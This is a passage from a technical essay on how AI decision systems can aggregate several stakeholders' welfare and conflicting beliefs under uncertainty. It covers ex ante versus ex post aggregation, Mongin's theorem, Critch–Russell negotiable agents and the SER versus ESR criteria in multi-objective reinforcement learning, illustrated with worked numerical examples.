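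The planner's maximin principle favours the path on which the greatest possible harm is smallest, without weighting that harm by the probability of a collision. This differs from both ex ante and ex post max-min in the sense used so far. Used alone, the principle would favour a path that is certain to cause a minor injury over one with a remote chance of a death, which is presumably one reason to combine it with the others.

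None of the three principles depends on whether people's risks coincide. For example, one path might have a 2% chance of injuring two cyclists together, and another a 4% chance of injuring just one of them, with each equally likely to be the victim. If the injuries are equally severe, both paths have the same average risk, the same difference in risk between the cyclists and the same greatest possible harm to either cyclist. But the first path leaves everyone unhurt 98% of the time, and the second only 96%. Ex post max-min would choose the first, while a planner averse to catastrophes would choose the second. To make either choice, the vehicle would have to estimate the chance of hitting both cyclists as well as the risk to each.

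## Stakeholders who disagree about the probabilities

The examples so far assumed that all stakeholders assign the same probabilities. In practice, the farmers below a dam may expect a dry summer while the people on the lake shore expect a wet one. Ex ante aggregation averages each person's utility using that person's own probabilities. Ex post aggregation combines the utilities first, so it needs a single set of probabilities for the combined score, which must be the system's own. The two methods can then rank options differently even if the welfare function is a plain sum, which would give the same ranking either way if everyone shared the same probabilities.

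### Agreement for opposite reasons

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If each is 85% sure of winning, each has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting, so both prefer to fight. The ex ante sum for the duel is therefore 0.2. But one man will win and the other will die, so their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins. The ex post sum is therefore −4 whatever probabilities the system uses.

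In 1997 Mongin named this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". The people involved disagree about both values and facts, but their disagreements cancel out. Mongin and Pivato give a numerical example in which two people compare a risky project with an alternative worth 0 to both.

| Person | Chance of state 1 | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 20 | −10 | 8 |
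| B | 0.4 | −10 | 20 | 8 |

Both want the project, because state 1 seems likely to A and state 2 seems likely to B. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, give a similar example about a bridge between an island and the mainland. The islanders expect and want most of the traffic to leave the island, while the mainlanders expect and want the opposite. Everyone supports the bridge, but Mongin and Pivato think the government shouldn't treat this support as decisive. In an earlier version of the paper, Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that people's judgements matter to society because of the reasons behind them, and here the two groups reject each other's reasons.

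A related objection to applying the ex ante Pareto principle when beliefs differ is that it gives people authority over facts as well as values. A system has no grounds for calling the islanders' preference for outgoing traffic mistaken, but it may have evidence against their prediction that the traffic will be outgoing.

The project in the table could still be a good one. Its total utility is 10 in either state, and A and B would each still expect 2 if they adopted the other's probabilities. The duel is different, because no shared estimate of the odds would make both men want to fight. Even there, Gilboa and colleagues say only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that it shouldn't take place.

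### Mongin's impossibility theorem

Mongin proved in 1995 that this conflict is general. His theorem uses Leonard Savage's theory of choice, in which a prospect assigns a consequence, but no probability, to each possible state of the world. If a person's preferences between prospects satisfy Savage's axioms, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility with a particular set of probabilities.

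Suppose that two people and the system all satisfy these axioms, that the system respects the ex ante Pareto principle, and that the two people rank at least one pair of prospects the same way. By the theorem, if the two people have different utility functions, they must assign the same probabilities.

Mongin and Pivato sketch the argument for two states. Let A's probabilities be p₁ and p₂, B's be q₁ and q₂, and the system's be r₁ and r₂. As in Harsanyi's proof, the Pareto principle makes the system's expected utility a weighted sum of the two people's, with weights a and b. For a prospect that leads to x in state 1 and y in state 2, this means (leaving out constants)

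r₁W(x) + r₂W(y) = a[p₁U_A(x) + p₂U_A(y)] + b[q₁U_B(x) + q₂U_B(y)].

The equation has to hold for every x and y, so the terms for each state must match separately:

r₁W(x) = ap₁U_A(x) + bq₁U_B(x)

r₂W(y) = ap₂U_A(y) + bq₂U_B(y)

The system therefore weighs A against B in the ratio ap₁ to bq₁ in state 1 and ap₂ to bq₂ in state 2. But it has only one utility function, W, so these ratios must be equal unless one person's utility function is a rescaled or reversed copy of the other's. Equal ratios mean that p₁/q₁ = p₂/q₂, and because each person's probabilities add up to 1, A and B must assign the same probabilities to the states.

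With equal weights and the probabilities in the table, the system would have to weight A and B 3 to 2 in state 1 and 2 to 3 in state 2, and no single utility function can do both.

The equation has solutions in special cases. If the two people have the same probabilities, the probabilities factor out and leave Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. If they have the same utilities, the utilities factor out instead, and the system's probabilities become a weighted average of the two people's. Giving one person no weight also works, but it makes the other a dictator.

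As before, making the system more cautious doesn't help. Its utility function could instead change with the state, but then we could no longer infer a unique set of probabilities from its choices. Pivato and Tchouante (2022) report in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that a few economists keep the full ex ante Pareto principle anyway. The resulting system's decisions don't maximise expected utility under any one set of beliefs.

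### Averaging people's beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues restrict the Pareto principle to prospects whose odds everyone agrees on. The principle then doesn't apply to the duel, because the two men disagree about who will win. If the system is indifferent between two such prospects whenever all the stakeholders are, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, and its probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs, which is called linear pooling.

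A condition about agreed probabilities surprisingly also constrains the system's probabilities for disputed events. The proof starts with events that every stakeholder considers 50% likely. Each stakeholder is indifferent between betting on such an event and betting against it, so the system must be too, which means it must also assign the event a probability of 50%. Gilboa and colleagues then use the geometry of the possible combinations of probabilities to extend the result to all other events.

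Linear pooling with equal weights gives each man an even chance of winning. Each then has an expected utility of −2 from the duel, so the system prefers no duel.

The method can go badly wrong when people have private information. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, somebody draws a card from a deck that contains one joker. Alice and Bob know that the card has a 0.49 chance of being red, a 0.49 chance of being black and a 0.02 chance of being the joker. Alice then learns that the card isn't black, and Bob learns that it isn't red.

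| | Red | Joker | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at first | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Alice, after her news | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Bob, after his news | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

The card must be the joker, but the average puts the chance of that at 4%. The restricted Pareto principle fails too. Alice and Bob agree that the odds of "red or black" against the joker are 96 to 4, and both prefer a bet on "red or black" to an equal bet on the joker. Under the principle, the system therefore has to choose a bet that is certain to lose. Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance.

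One might reply that linear pooling is meant only for the beliefs people hold before receiving private information. Mongin and Pivato answer that the line between prior beliefs and new information is partly a matter of convention, and that the beliefs people bring to real decisions already reflect what they have learned. The published version of Pivato and Tchouante's *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the restricted principle also knows enough to pool their private information. In the card example, the zero probabilities show what each person has ruled out.

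Franz Dietrich proved a similar theorem in 2021 in which the system uses a weighted geometric average, which fits better with the standard rule for updating probabilities. This average gives the right answer in the card example because it assigns zero probability to anything either person has ruled out. But it doesn't generally combine separate pieces of evidence correctly. If two people start from even odds and independent evidence takes each of them to 80%, the combined evidence supports a probability of about 94%, but either kind of average gives 80%.

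Pivato and Tchouante argue that the right way to combine people's beliefs depends on where those beliefs came from, which is irrelevant to how to weigh people's welfare. They see no reason for one theorem to settle both questions, so they use one condition to derive a weighted sum of utilities and another to derive a rule for combining beliefs. This separation makes sense for an AI system. A poorly informed stakeholder should have little influence on the system's weather forecast, but the system should not give less weight to a flood in their home for that reason.

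A system could also keep a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that if the Pareto principle applies only when people rank the possible consequences the same way, every estimate in the system's range must be a mixture of the stakeholders' estimates. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) changes the condition and obtains a complementary requirement that the range include at least one mixture of each combination of the stakeholders' estimates.

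### Telling a bet from a useful trade

Restricting the Pareto principle to cases where stakeholders agree on the probabilities excludes many worthwhile deals. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) therefore propose a weaker restriction in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Everyone the choice affects must prefer the option given their own beliefs, and there must also be at least one set of probabilities under which all of them would prefer it, even if none of them believes those probabilities.

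Suppose Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, with Ann betting that it will. Ann thinks the chance is ⅔ and Bill thinks it is ⅓, so each expects to end up with about $1.33. But if they shared a probability p, Ann would expect 2p dollars and Bill 2(1 − p). These amounts add up to $2, so they can't both be more than $1, and the bet fails the test.

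Agnes, by contrast, has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose her $1 million investment if it failed. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry puts it at only 0.3 but is willing to invest the $1 million for half the profit. Their beliefs differ by more than Ann's and Bill's, yet the deal passes the test, because Barry would want it at any probability above one in six. The deal is attractive because it lets them share a risk, not because they disagree.

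The project worth 20 or −10 also passes, since both people would want it if they shared any probability of state 1 between ⅓ and ⅔. The duel fails because no shared probability would make both men want to fight. The first man's chance of winning would have to be above ⅚ for him to want the duel and below ⅙ for the second man to want it.

This test is practical for software because, once the system knows that all the stakeholders prefer an option, it needs only their utilities, not their beliefs. But the test doesn't help when stakeholders disagree about which option is better, and it doesn't detect complementary ignorance. Alice and Bob's losing bet passes the test because both would have preferred it under the odds they started with.

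Screening out bets consistently may also be hard. Mongin and Pivato mention a paradox from the economists Hervé Crès and Mich Tvede, in which a regulator who approves several related non-speculative trades has to approve every trade, including speculative ones.

### Separating agreed odds from disputed ones

Mongin and Pivato propose dividing uncertainty into an objective source, whose probabilities people agree on, and a subjective source, whose probabilities they disagree on. For example, if a dam operator used a lottery to decide which farm gets water first, everyone would accept the odds of the lottery but still disagree about the chance of rain.

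They then prove that there are two ways to reconcile the ex ante and ex post approaches as far as possible. One keeps the ex ante Pareto principle in full. The system adds up people's expected utilities, using the shared odds for the lottery and each person's own odds for the rain, and has no probabilities of its own for the rain. Its weights then depend on the weather, so if it rains, the people who thought rain most likely count for more.

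The other keeps the ex post approach in full. The system uses its own probabilities for rain and applies the Pareto principle only to the lottery, with the weather held fixed. For any given weather, it still maximises a weighted sum of people's expected utilities.

Mongin and Pivato favour the ex post version in the 2016 paper, and in the 2019 version they credit it with avoiding both spurious unanimity and complementary ignorance. It avoids both by putting no restriction on how the system's probabilities for the rain relate to anyone else's. This prevents a wrong answer but, as they acknowledge, doesn't supply the right one, so the designer still needs a good forecast.

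### Outcomes that contain further gambles

Ex post aggregation also assumes that the designer can identify outcomes with no uncertainty left in them. The philosophers Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse argued in 2003 that there are never really any such outcomes, because an outcome in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. As the designer refines the description, the ex post ranking of two options can reverse repeatedly.

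In the duel example, if "a duel takes place" counts as a single outcome, each man values it at 0.1, so an ex post sum favours the duel. If the planner splits that outcome into "the first man wins" and "the second man wins", the sum is −4 in both cases and the planner rejects the duel. Splitting those outcomes further, by a later event that the men also disagree about, could reverse the ranking again. The ex ante ranking stays the same because each man's expected utility already includes everything he believes about what follows. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse conclude that there is no real ex post alternative to the ex ante principle.

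Mongin and Pivato reply that the argument favours the ex ante approach only if the choice is all or nothing, and that it may support a compromise when one is available. A designer using a weighted sum can also limit the problem by describing the outcomes in more detail, until the stakeholders agree about the odds of whatever might follow. Adding further detail then doesn't change the result, because when the odds are shared, a weighted sum is the same whether the stakeholders' values are combined before or after averaging.

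The problem is easy to overlook in software that scores outcomes by asking people to rate them. If users rate an investment plan when they receive it, their ratings include their own forecasts of how it will perform. Averaging the ratings therefore relies on each user's beliefs about the market, even though it looks like ex post aggregation.

### An agent that settles bets

AI researchers Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study an agent that does honour each person's beliefs. It makes a series of decisions for several principals, the people or organisations it acts for. Critch and Russell look for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those that can't be made better in one principal's view without becoming worse in another's.

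In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy before the colour is known.

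The robot can find the policy by giving Alice and Bob equal weights at the start and maximising the weighted sum of their expected utilities. Alice's expected utility is 0.9 times her utility if the cake is red plus 0.1 times her utility if it is green, and Bob's has the two numbers reversed. Grouping the terms by colour gives

- if red, 0.45 × Alice's utility + 0.05 × Bob's utility
- if green, 0.05 × Alice's utility + 0.45 × Bob's utility.

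Once the robot sees a red cake, only the first line matters. Rescaling its weights to add up to 1 gives 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob.

| Action after seeing a red cake | Score with fixed weights (½, ½) | Score with updated weights (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 15 | 3 |

The robot splits the cake if its weights are fixed and gives Alice all of it if they are updated. Critch and Russell prove that no choice of fixed weights lets both principals expect 27, even if the robot uses the colour to break ties.

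Their general theorem covers any number of decisions. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the agent always chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂].

P₁(observations) is the probability that the first principal originally assigned to everything the agent has observed, given the agent's actions. E₁[U₁] is the first principal's expected utility under their own beliefs, updated on those observations. A principal whose beliefs predicted the observations better therefore gains influence. If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

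The same changing weights caused the contradiction in Mongin's theorem. Critch and Russell avoid the contradiction because they don't require the agent to keep the same utility function whatever it observes.

The agent changes whose interests it serves as it learns from evidence, although the formula looks like ordinary learning. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, compares this process to uncertainty about a hidden variable that determines both how the world works and which principal's utility function is correct. Critch calls this variable a fiction, since the colour of a cake could not reveal that Alice's interests matter more than Bob's.

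### From the theorem to a working agent

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and tested it in FrozenLake, a small grid world with slippery ice. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move failed 20% of the time.

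When moves always worked, the agent set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned and went to goal 1. If the weights had started equal, eight successes would have given the first principal about 86% of the total, because the second principal's beliefs gave them a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 17%. In a slippery world, the first move failed. The first principal had considered failure impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

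Desai and colleagues also estimated the future reward the losing principal would expect at each step, by running 100 simulations under that principal's beliefs. In the world where moves always worked, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent changed direction, then fell sharply. Desai and colleagues point out that a principal in this position might be tempted to stop cooperating. A policy that both principals liked at the start can therefore fail unless something binds the losing principal to it.

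The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. That excludes cases like the card draw, where Alice and Bob would change their minds as soon as they shared their information. Critch suggests that principals might trade information for influence over the agent, but leaves the method for future work.

Critch also lists the problem that principals may lie about their beliefs. In the cake example, suppose Bob claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, the weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, which is close enough for the robot to split the cake. If the cake is green, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.5 and Bob gets everything. By his real beliefs, Bob expects 29 instead of 27. Alice expects 18, less than she would get from an even split.

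### Honouring the bet or using the system's estimate

A designer who adopts the Critch–Russell formula aggregates ex ante, while one who gives the system its own probabilities and a fixed weighted sum aggregates ex post. Under the second approach, the robot would always split the cake, because splitting gives a total utility of 40 whatever the colour, compared with 30 if one person gets everything. The all-or-nothing policy also fails the no-betting test, because no single probability would make both people want it. Alice would want it only if the chance of red were above ⅔, and Bob only if it were below ⅓.

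The best argument for honouring such bets is that people may not agree to share a system otherwise. Critch and Russell consider two nations that could either run a powerful AI system jointly or race to build their own. If each nation expects more from a joint system that respects its beliefs, they are more likely to build one. A nation might also reasonably distrust the system's own estimate of the probabilities if its rival had supplied most of the training data.

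It is much less clear whether good predictors inherently deserve more influence. Mongin and Pivato note that good predictors probably prepared better, which might deserve a reward, and that people might accept these weights because the weights reflect how important each state seemed to them beforehand. But those who predicted badly are probably less prepared and may need more help. A third view is that luck or skill in forecasting shouldn't decide ethical questions at all.

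The dam example shows a drawback of rewarding good predictors. Suppose the farmers and the lakeside residents start with equal weights, and the farmers think there is a 40% chance of very heavy rain while the residents think there is a 10% chance. If the rain comes, the weights become 80% for the farmers and 20% for the residents. The gates would then protect the residents' homes least in the situation the residents had underestimated. This might have seemed like a good trade to the residents given their earlier beliefs, but few people would think it a fair way to run a public dam.

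Using the system's own estimate avoids this and lets the system combine evidence that no stakeholder has in full, as in the card example. But the system then overrules choices that everyone prefers, and everyone is harmed if its forecast is wrong. This approach therefore requires a forecast that stakeholders can inspect and challenge, preferably one with a record of past accuracy.

The case for allowing bets is strongest when a few well-informed principals have negotiated the system's policy and can tolerate losing. It is much weaker when the system serves people who never agreed to it or whose basic needs are at stake. In either case, it makes sense to let stakeholders exchange information first, since this will resolve some disagreements, and then to check whether any shared estimate of the probabilities would justify the option they all prefer. If none would, the option is purely a bet,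 and principals who still want to make it can often bet money separately, without giving the winner control of the system.

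## Whether to judge a learning agent by each run or by its average

Even when everyone agrees on the probabilities, the designer of a learning agent has to decide which results to average. In reinforcement learning, a run is one complete pass through the task, such as a season of setting dam gates or one patient's course of treatment. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each reward is a list with one number per objective or stakeholder, and a run's return is the list of their totals over the run.

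The designer can score each run and then average the scores (expected scalarised returns, or ESR, the ex post order), or score the average return (scalarised expected returns, or SER, the ex ante order).

The usual advice on choosing between SER and ESR comes from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013). SER suits a policy that the same user runs many times, if the returns accumulate from one run to the next. ESR suits a policy that is used only a few times or serves a different user in each run. In the survey's example, one action leads, with equal probability, either to rewards of (3, 0) at every later step or to rewards of (0, 3) at every later step. Another action gives (1, 1) at every later step. If the welfare function multiplies the two totals, the first action scores 2.25 times as much as the second under SER, but scores zero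 under ESR.

Roijers and colleagues knew of no earlier work in the field that used ESR, although it seemed to fit many real problems better, such as choosing drugs that relieve symptoms but have side effects. A policy might give one patient strong relief with severe side effects and the next patient little of either. The average over patients could look excellent, but each patient would probably be unhappy with the treatment.

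The advice has changed little since. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, contrast a patient with a company that processes many videos a day and cares about its average power use and speed. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, also treat the two criteria as suited to different decisions. Fairness research, however, often uses SER by default. *FairDICE* (2025), for example, defines fair multi-objective learning as maximising the welfare of expected returns.

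### Advice written for one user

In the drug example, both objectives belong to the patient. If the welfare function describes how the patient trades relief against side effects, ESR is the patient's expected utility, and a doctor who maximises it does what the patient wants.

This reasoning doesn't carry over to several stakeholders. In the running example, a coin toss gives two people (9, 1) or (1, 9), and the alternative gives them (4, 4) for certain. If each person goes through only one run, the usual advice is to use ESR, which favours (4, 4) under Nash welfare. But each person expects 5 from the toss, so both would rather have the toss. A designer therefore can't justify ESR here by what either person wants for themselves, and has to judge that an unequal result is bad even when everyone had a fair chance.

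### When the same people return

Suppose instead that the same two people go through n independent tosses and care about their average utility per run. If the coin favours the first person in a share X of the runs, the two averages are 1 + 8X and 9 − 8X. Their product is

(1 + 8X)(9 − 8X) = 25 − 64(X − ½)².

For n fair tosses, the expected value of (X − ½)² is 1/(4n), so the expected Nash welfare of the two averages is 25 − 16/n. The same calculation for max-min uses the expected value of the lower of the two averages.

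| Number of runs | Expected product | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 17 | 3 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 4.02 |
| 100 | 24.8 | 4.68 |
| Limit | 25 | 5 |
| (4, 4) in every run | 16 | 4 |

The first row contains the ESR scores from the running example, and the limits are the SER scores. As the number of runs grows, ESR applied to people's average outcomes therefore approaches SER. The toss overtakes the certain option after two runs under the product rule but after ten under max-min, so how many runs count as "many" depends on the welfare function.

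These figures assume that the runs are independent. If every pair of runs has the same correlation ρ, the expected product approaches 25 − 16ρ instead of 25. With a correlation above 9/16, the toss's expected product never reaches the certain 16. Long spells of dry years could have this effect on the farmers below a dam.

The agent's own randomness can cause the same problem. An agent might toss a coin once, when the designer deploys it, and favour the winner in every run. Its expected product stays at 9. Under SER it scores 25, the same as an agent that tosses a coin before each run, because each person's expected return is 5 in both cases. A designer who relies on SER therefore has to check both whether the agent randomises and how often.

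If the agent can choose who gets the 9, it can do better by alternating between the two people than by flipping a coin. After two runs each person has averaged exactly 5, so the score is 25 under both criteria, compared with 17 for the coin under ESR. Roijers and colleagues adapt a similar case from a 1982 paper by D. J. White. The actions give (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and alternating between the first two is better for both objectives than always choosing the third if the discount factor is above 0.5. To alternate, the agent must remember whose turn it is. Siddique, Li and Cao likewise argue that policies with a record of past rewards can be fairer because they can make up for earlier inequality.

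Repetition also helps only if a good run can make up for a bad one. Someone who receives extra money this month can save it for the next, but an extra dose of medicine next month may not undo the harm of missing a dose this month.

### When every run serves new people

Now suppose each of a hundred runs serves a different pair of people. The toss gives about 100 people a utility of 9 and about 100 people a utility of 1. More runs make the totals easier to predict, but they don't make people's utilities more equal. If the designer treats all 200 people as one group and takes the geometric mean of their utilities, the toss scores about 3 and the certain option scores 4.

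SER still favours the toss. Since the results don't even out for anyone, the designer has to justify the toss by arguing that a fair chance has value in itself, or that a policy should respect the gamble everyone would have preferred beforehand. Both arguments apply equally well to one run or many.

How a designer labels the objectives can hide this problem. Suppose a system reviews one applicant from the north and one from the south in each run. The average results for northerners and southerners may both settle at 5, although each applicant applies only once and receives either 9 or 1. The two regions are treated equally over time, which may be what the designer wants, but the individual applicants are not.

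### The case for judging each run

Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility*, argue that research on fairness has neglected ESR. In their example, power plants that supply several districts of a city have to serve every district adequately each day, not just on average, to keep public support.

They also describe a game in which two agents each choose between actions a and b. Both agents receive the same pair of rewards, one for each objective.

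| | Second agent chooses a | Second agent chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses a | (1, 1) | (0, 11) |
| First agent chooses b | (11, 0) | (5, 5) |

The agents could always choose b, which gives the equal result, or toss a coin between the two unequal results. With Nash welfare, the equal result scores 25 under both SER and ESR. The coin toss scores 5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25 under SER but 0 under ESR, because one objective always gets nothing. The game itself has no randomness, so the difference comes entirely from the agents' decision to randomise.

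Chouaki and colleagues conclude that (5, 5) is fairer because it is fair both in every run and on average. This is convincing if the game happens once, or if each game affects different people. If the same people play n times and their rewards accumulate, the expected product of their average rewards per game under the coin is 30.25 × (1 − 1/n), which exceeds 25 from the sixth game onward. A supporter of ESR who looks at six games together should therefore prefer the coin. For the power plants, judging each day separately is right only because a surplus of electricity tomorrow doesn't help a district that has none today.

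Another of their examples concerns an agent whose first objective has fallen behind. With illustrative numbers, the totals so far are (0, 10). The agent can finish with (10, 10) for certain or gamble between final totals of (0, 20) and (20, 2). The gamble scores higher under SER, by 110 to 100, because its average totals are (10, 11). The certain result scores higher under ESR, by 100 to 20. An agent trained on SER won't help an objective just because it knows the objective is behind, if the possible results balance on average.

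Chouaki and colleagues then train teams of agents under ESR. Each agent chooses its own actions and learns from the product of the team's totals at the end of a run. In the first test, two agents on a 10-by-10 grid deliver supplies to two types of household, with three households of each type. Each agent carries enough for two households. The team learns to score close to 4, which requires serving two households of each type.

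In the second test, three agents make up to nine deliveries to three types of household. The score is the product of the number of deliveries to each type, so (4, 4, 1) scores 16, (4, 3, 2) scores 24, and (3, 3, 3) scores the maximum of 27. The team's average score reaches 25, from which Chouaki and colleagues infer that it has learned fair allocations. The average alone supports a weaker conclusion, because a team could reach 25 by scoring 27 in a third of its runs and 24 in the rest. With any ESR objective, a high average doesn't guarantee a fair result in every run.

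The objectives in these tests also represent types of household, not individual households. Even a perfect score in the first test leaves one household of each type without a delivery. If the agents skipped the same two households in every run, the score wouldn't change.

The experiments show that separate agents can learn to balance objectives within a run. Several alternatives failed, including a standard algorithm that received the product as a single reward at the end. The method works best when every agent knows the whole team's totals so far, which may not be realistic. In a separate gathering task, Chouaki and colleagues let agents tell nearby teammates what they had collected. These agents did somewhat worse than agents with full information but better than agents that ignored past rewards. But none of the tests includes a team trained on the Nash welfare of its average returns, so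 they don't measure how much fairness ESR adds in practice.

### The case for judging the average

In their paper on adjusting trained agents, Siddique and colleagues instead favour SER because the welfare function is non-linear. Non-linearity shows only that the two criteria differ, not that SER is better.

Their method starts with an agent trained to maximise the sum of all the objectives. Without retraining it, they add a second network, QFair, which estimates how much each possible action would contribute to welfare, as measured by the generalised Gini function. QFair learns from recorded runs of the original agent, with some random actions mixed in. At each step, the system combines the agent's preferences with QFair's scores, and the designer sets how much weight the scores get.

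QFair needs the totals so far, as an example in the paper shows. An agent can add 1 to either of two objectives at the end of a run. If the totals are (10, 2), it should add to the second, and if they are (2, 10), it should add to the first. With Gini weights of ¾ and ¼, adding to the lower total scores 4.75 and adding to the higher one scores 4.25.

This example actually supports ESR. Suppose the two sets of totals are equally likely. An agent that always helps the objective that is behind ends with (10, 3) or (3, 10), and one that always helps the objective that is ahead ends with (11, 2) or (2, 11). Both average to (6.5, 6.5), so they score the same under SER. Only ESR gives the agent a reason to help the objective that is behind.

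The mathematics has the same mismatch. Siddique and colleagues state their goal as the welfare of expected returns, W(E[R]), where R is the return. To train QFair, they reward each action by the amount it adds to the welfare of the totals so far. Over a run, these rewards add up to the welfare of the final totals minus the welfare of zero totals. Their average over runs is therefore the ESR objective, E[W(R)], minus a constant. Siddique and colleagues treat the two objectives as equivalent, but they generally differ if returns vary between runs. For the coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9), this Gini function gives 5 under the stated goal and 3 under the ESR objective that QFair learns.

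Siddique and colleagues test the method on three simulated tasks: protecting two endangered species, collecting three kinds of resource in a maze, and harvesting four crops. In the species task, the adjusted agents produced the most balanced populations and the highest minimum population. In the other two tasks, the results for PPO, a standard learning algorithm, are less encouraging. The coefficient of variation measures inequality between objectives, so lower values mean more equality.

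| Task | Agent | Total reward | Coefficient of variation | Lowest objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Original | 290 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Maze | Adjusted with QFair | 296 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Maze | Trained for welfare | 280 | 0.29 | 57 |
| Crops | Original | 700 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Crops | Adjusted with QFair | 804 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Crops | Trained for welfare | 483 | 0.28 | 52 |

QFair reduced inequality and raised the total, but left the worst-off objective with almost nothing. Training for welfare from the start did much better for that objective, though in the crop task it lowered the total by almost a third. The improvement also wasn't reliable, because agents trained for welfare with the other two algorithms still left the worst crop close to zero.

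Siddique and colleagues compute welfare scores by averaging the returns of 100 runs and then applying the Gini function. They thus train QFair on the ESR objective but evaluate it by SER, so good results can't show that SER is the right goal. SER is also a questionable measure for the species task. If the sea otters died out in half of the simulated futures and the abalone, a shellfish they eat, died out in the other half, the average populations could look balanced. A real reserve has only one future, so the usual advice for a single run would be to use ESR.

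### Utility at every step

A run isn't always the right unit either. Mertens and colleagues point out that some effects on utility are immediate. A hard collision can injure a driver, and many light bumps don't add up to one hard collision. In such cases, the designer can apply the utility function to the reward at each step and then add up the results. Mertens and colleagues call this returns of scalarised rewards (RSR).

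When the goal is fairness between people, scoring each step separately rules out taking turns. If two people alternate between (9, 1) and (1, 9), the product of their payoffs is 9 at every step, so the system chooses (4, 4), which scores 16. But over two steps, taking turns gives each person 10, while the equal option gives each only 8. Scoring each step separately makes sense for harms that later benefits can't offset, but it misses gains like this when people can wait for their turn.

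Mertens and colleagues compare the three timescales in a simulated workplace where three employees handle toxic substances. Each day, an agent assigns them to three tasks with toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. An employee's dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the employee's skill, plus random variation. The skill levels are 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, so the most toxic task gives the most skilled employee a dose of 17.5 and the least skilled one 56. The safety thresholds are 25 per day and 400 per 30-day month, and each run lasts a month.

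The agents learned different schedules:

- The ESR agent rotated the staff and kept everyone's monthly dose near 400, although some daily doses exceeded 25.
- The SER agent rotated the two more skilled employees to keep them under the monthly threshold and, in the paper's word, "sacrificed" the third.
- The RSR agent avoided switching and kept people on tasks that matched their skills.
- An agent trained on the product of all three measures gave the third employee the most toxic task even more often than the SER agent did.

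Mertens and colleagues conclude that a designer may need to consider several timescales at once. They describe the employees as safe under the ESR and RSR schedules, but this appears to be wrong, because if the most skilled employee always does the most toxic task, the daily dose of 17.5 is under the limit but adds up to 525 in a month.

No schedule can keep everyone's expected monthly dose at or below 400. Dividing each employee's daily dose by one minus their skill gives the toxicity of their task, and the three toxicities always add up to 105 a day, or 3,150 over 30 days. If each employee received a monthly dose of 400, the same calculation would give a total of only 3,100. If all three receive the same dose, the lowest it can be is about 406. Mertens and colleagues also recognise that the three employees cannot all be safe in this problem and that the employer needs more staff or better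 protection.

The formula for monthly utility also casts doubt on the contrast between ESR and SER. The objective is the sum of the three employees' utilities, each of which is close to 1 when the dose is well below 400, exactly ½ at 400, and close to 0 when the dose is far above 400. Equal doses of 406 give a total of about 1.4. If the third employee does the most toxic task every day, that person's dose is 1,680, but the other two can receive only about 188 and 120, and the total is almost 2. Random variation changes these figures little, so the unequal assignment scores better under both criteria.

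The ESR agent therefore probably hadn't found the best policy for its own objective. Mertens and colleagues used a different learning algorithm for each criterion, with three training runs each, and they present the experiment only as an illustration. The sacrifice follows mainly from the S-shaped utility function, which makes it worthwhile to give up on one person once it's impossible to keep everyone under the threshold. To prevent this, a designer has to change the welfare function, for example to max-min, because changing the order of averaging won't be enough.

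The broader point about timescales still holds. Mertens and colleagues mention a company that wants to reduce its average time to complete an order, which determines its costs, but also to avoid occasional very long waits, because those customers will leave bad reviews. Neither SER nor ESR alone covers both concerns.

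## Objectives that seek fair chances and fair results together

A designer who cares about people's chances as well as their results can calculate the ex ante and ex post scores and take a weighted average of the two:

λW(E[u]) + (1 − λ)E[W(u)].

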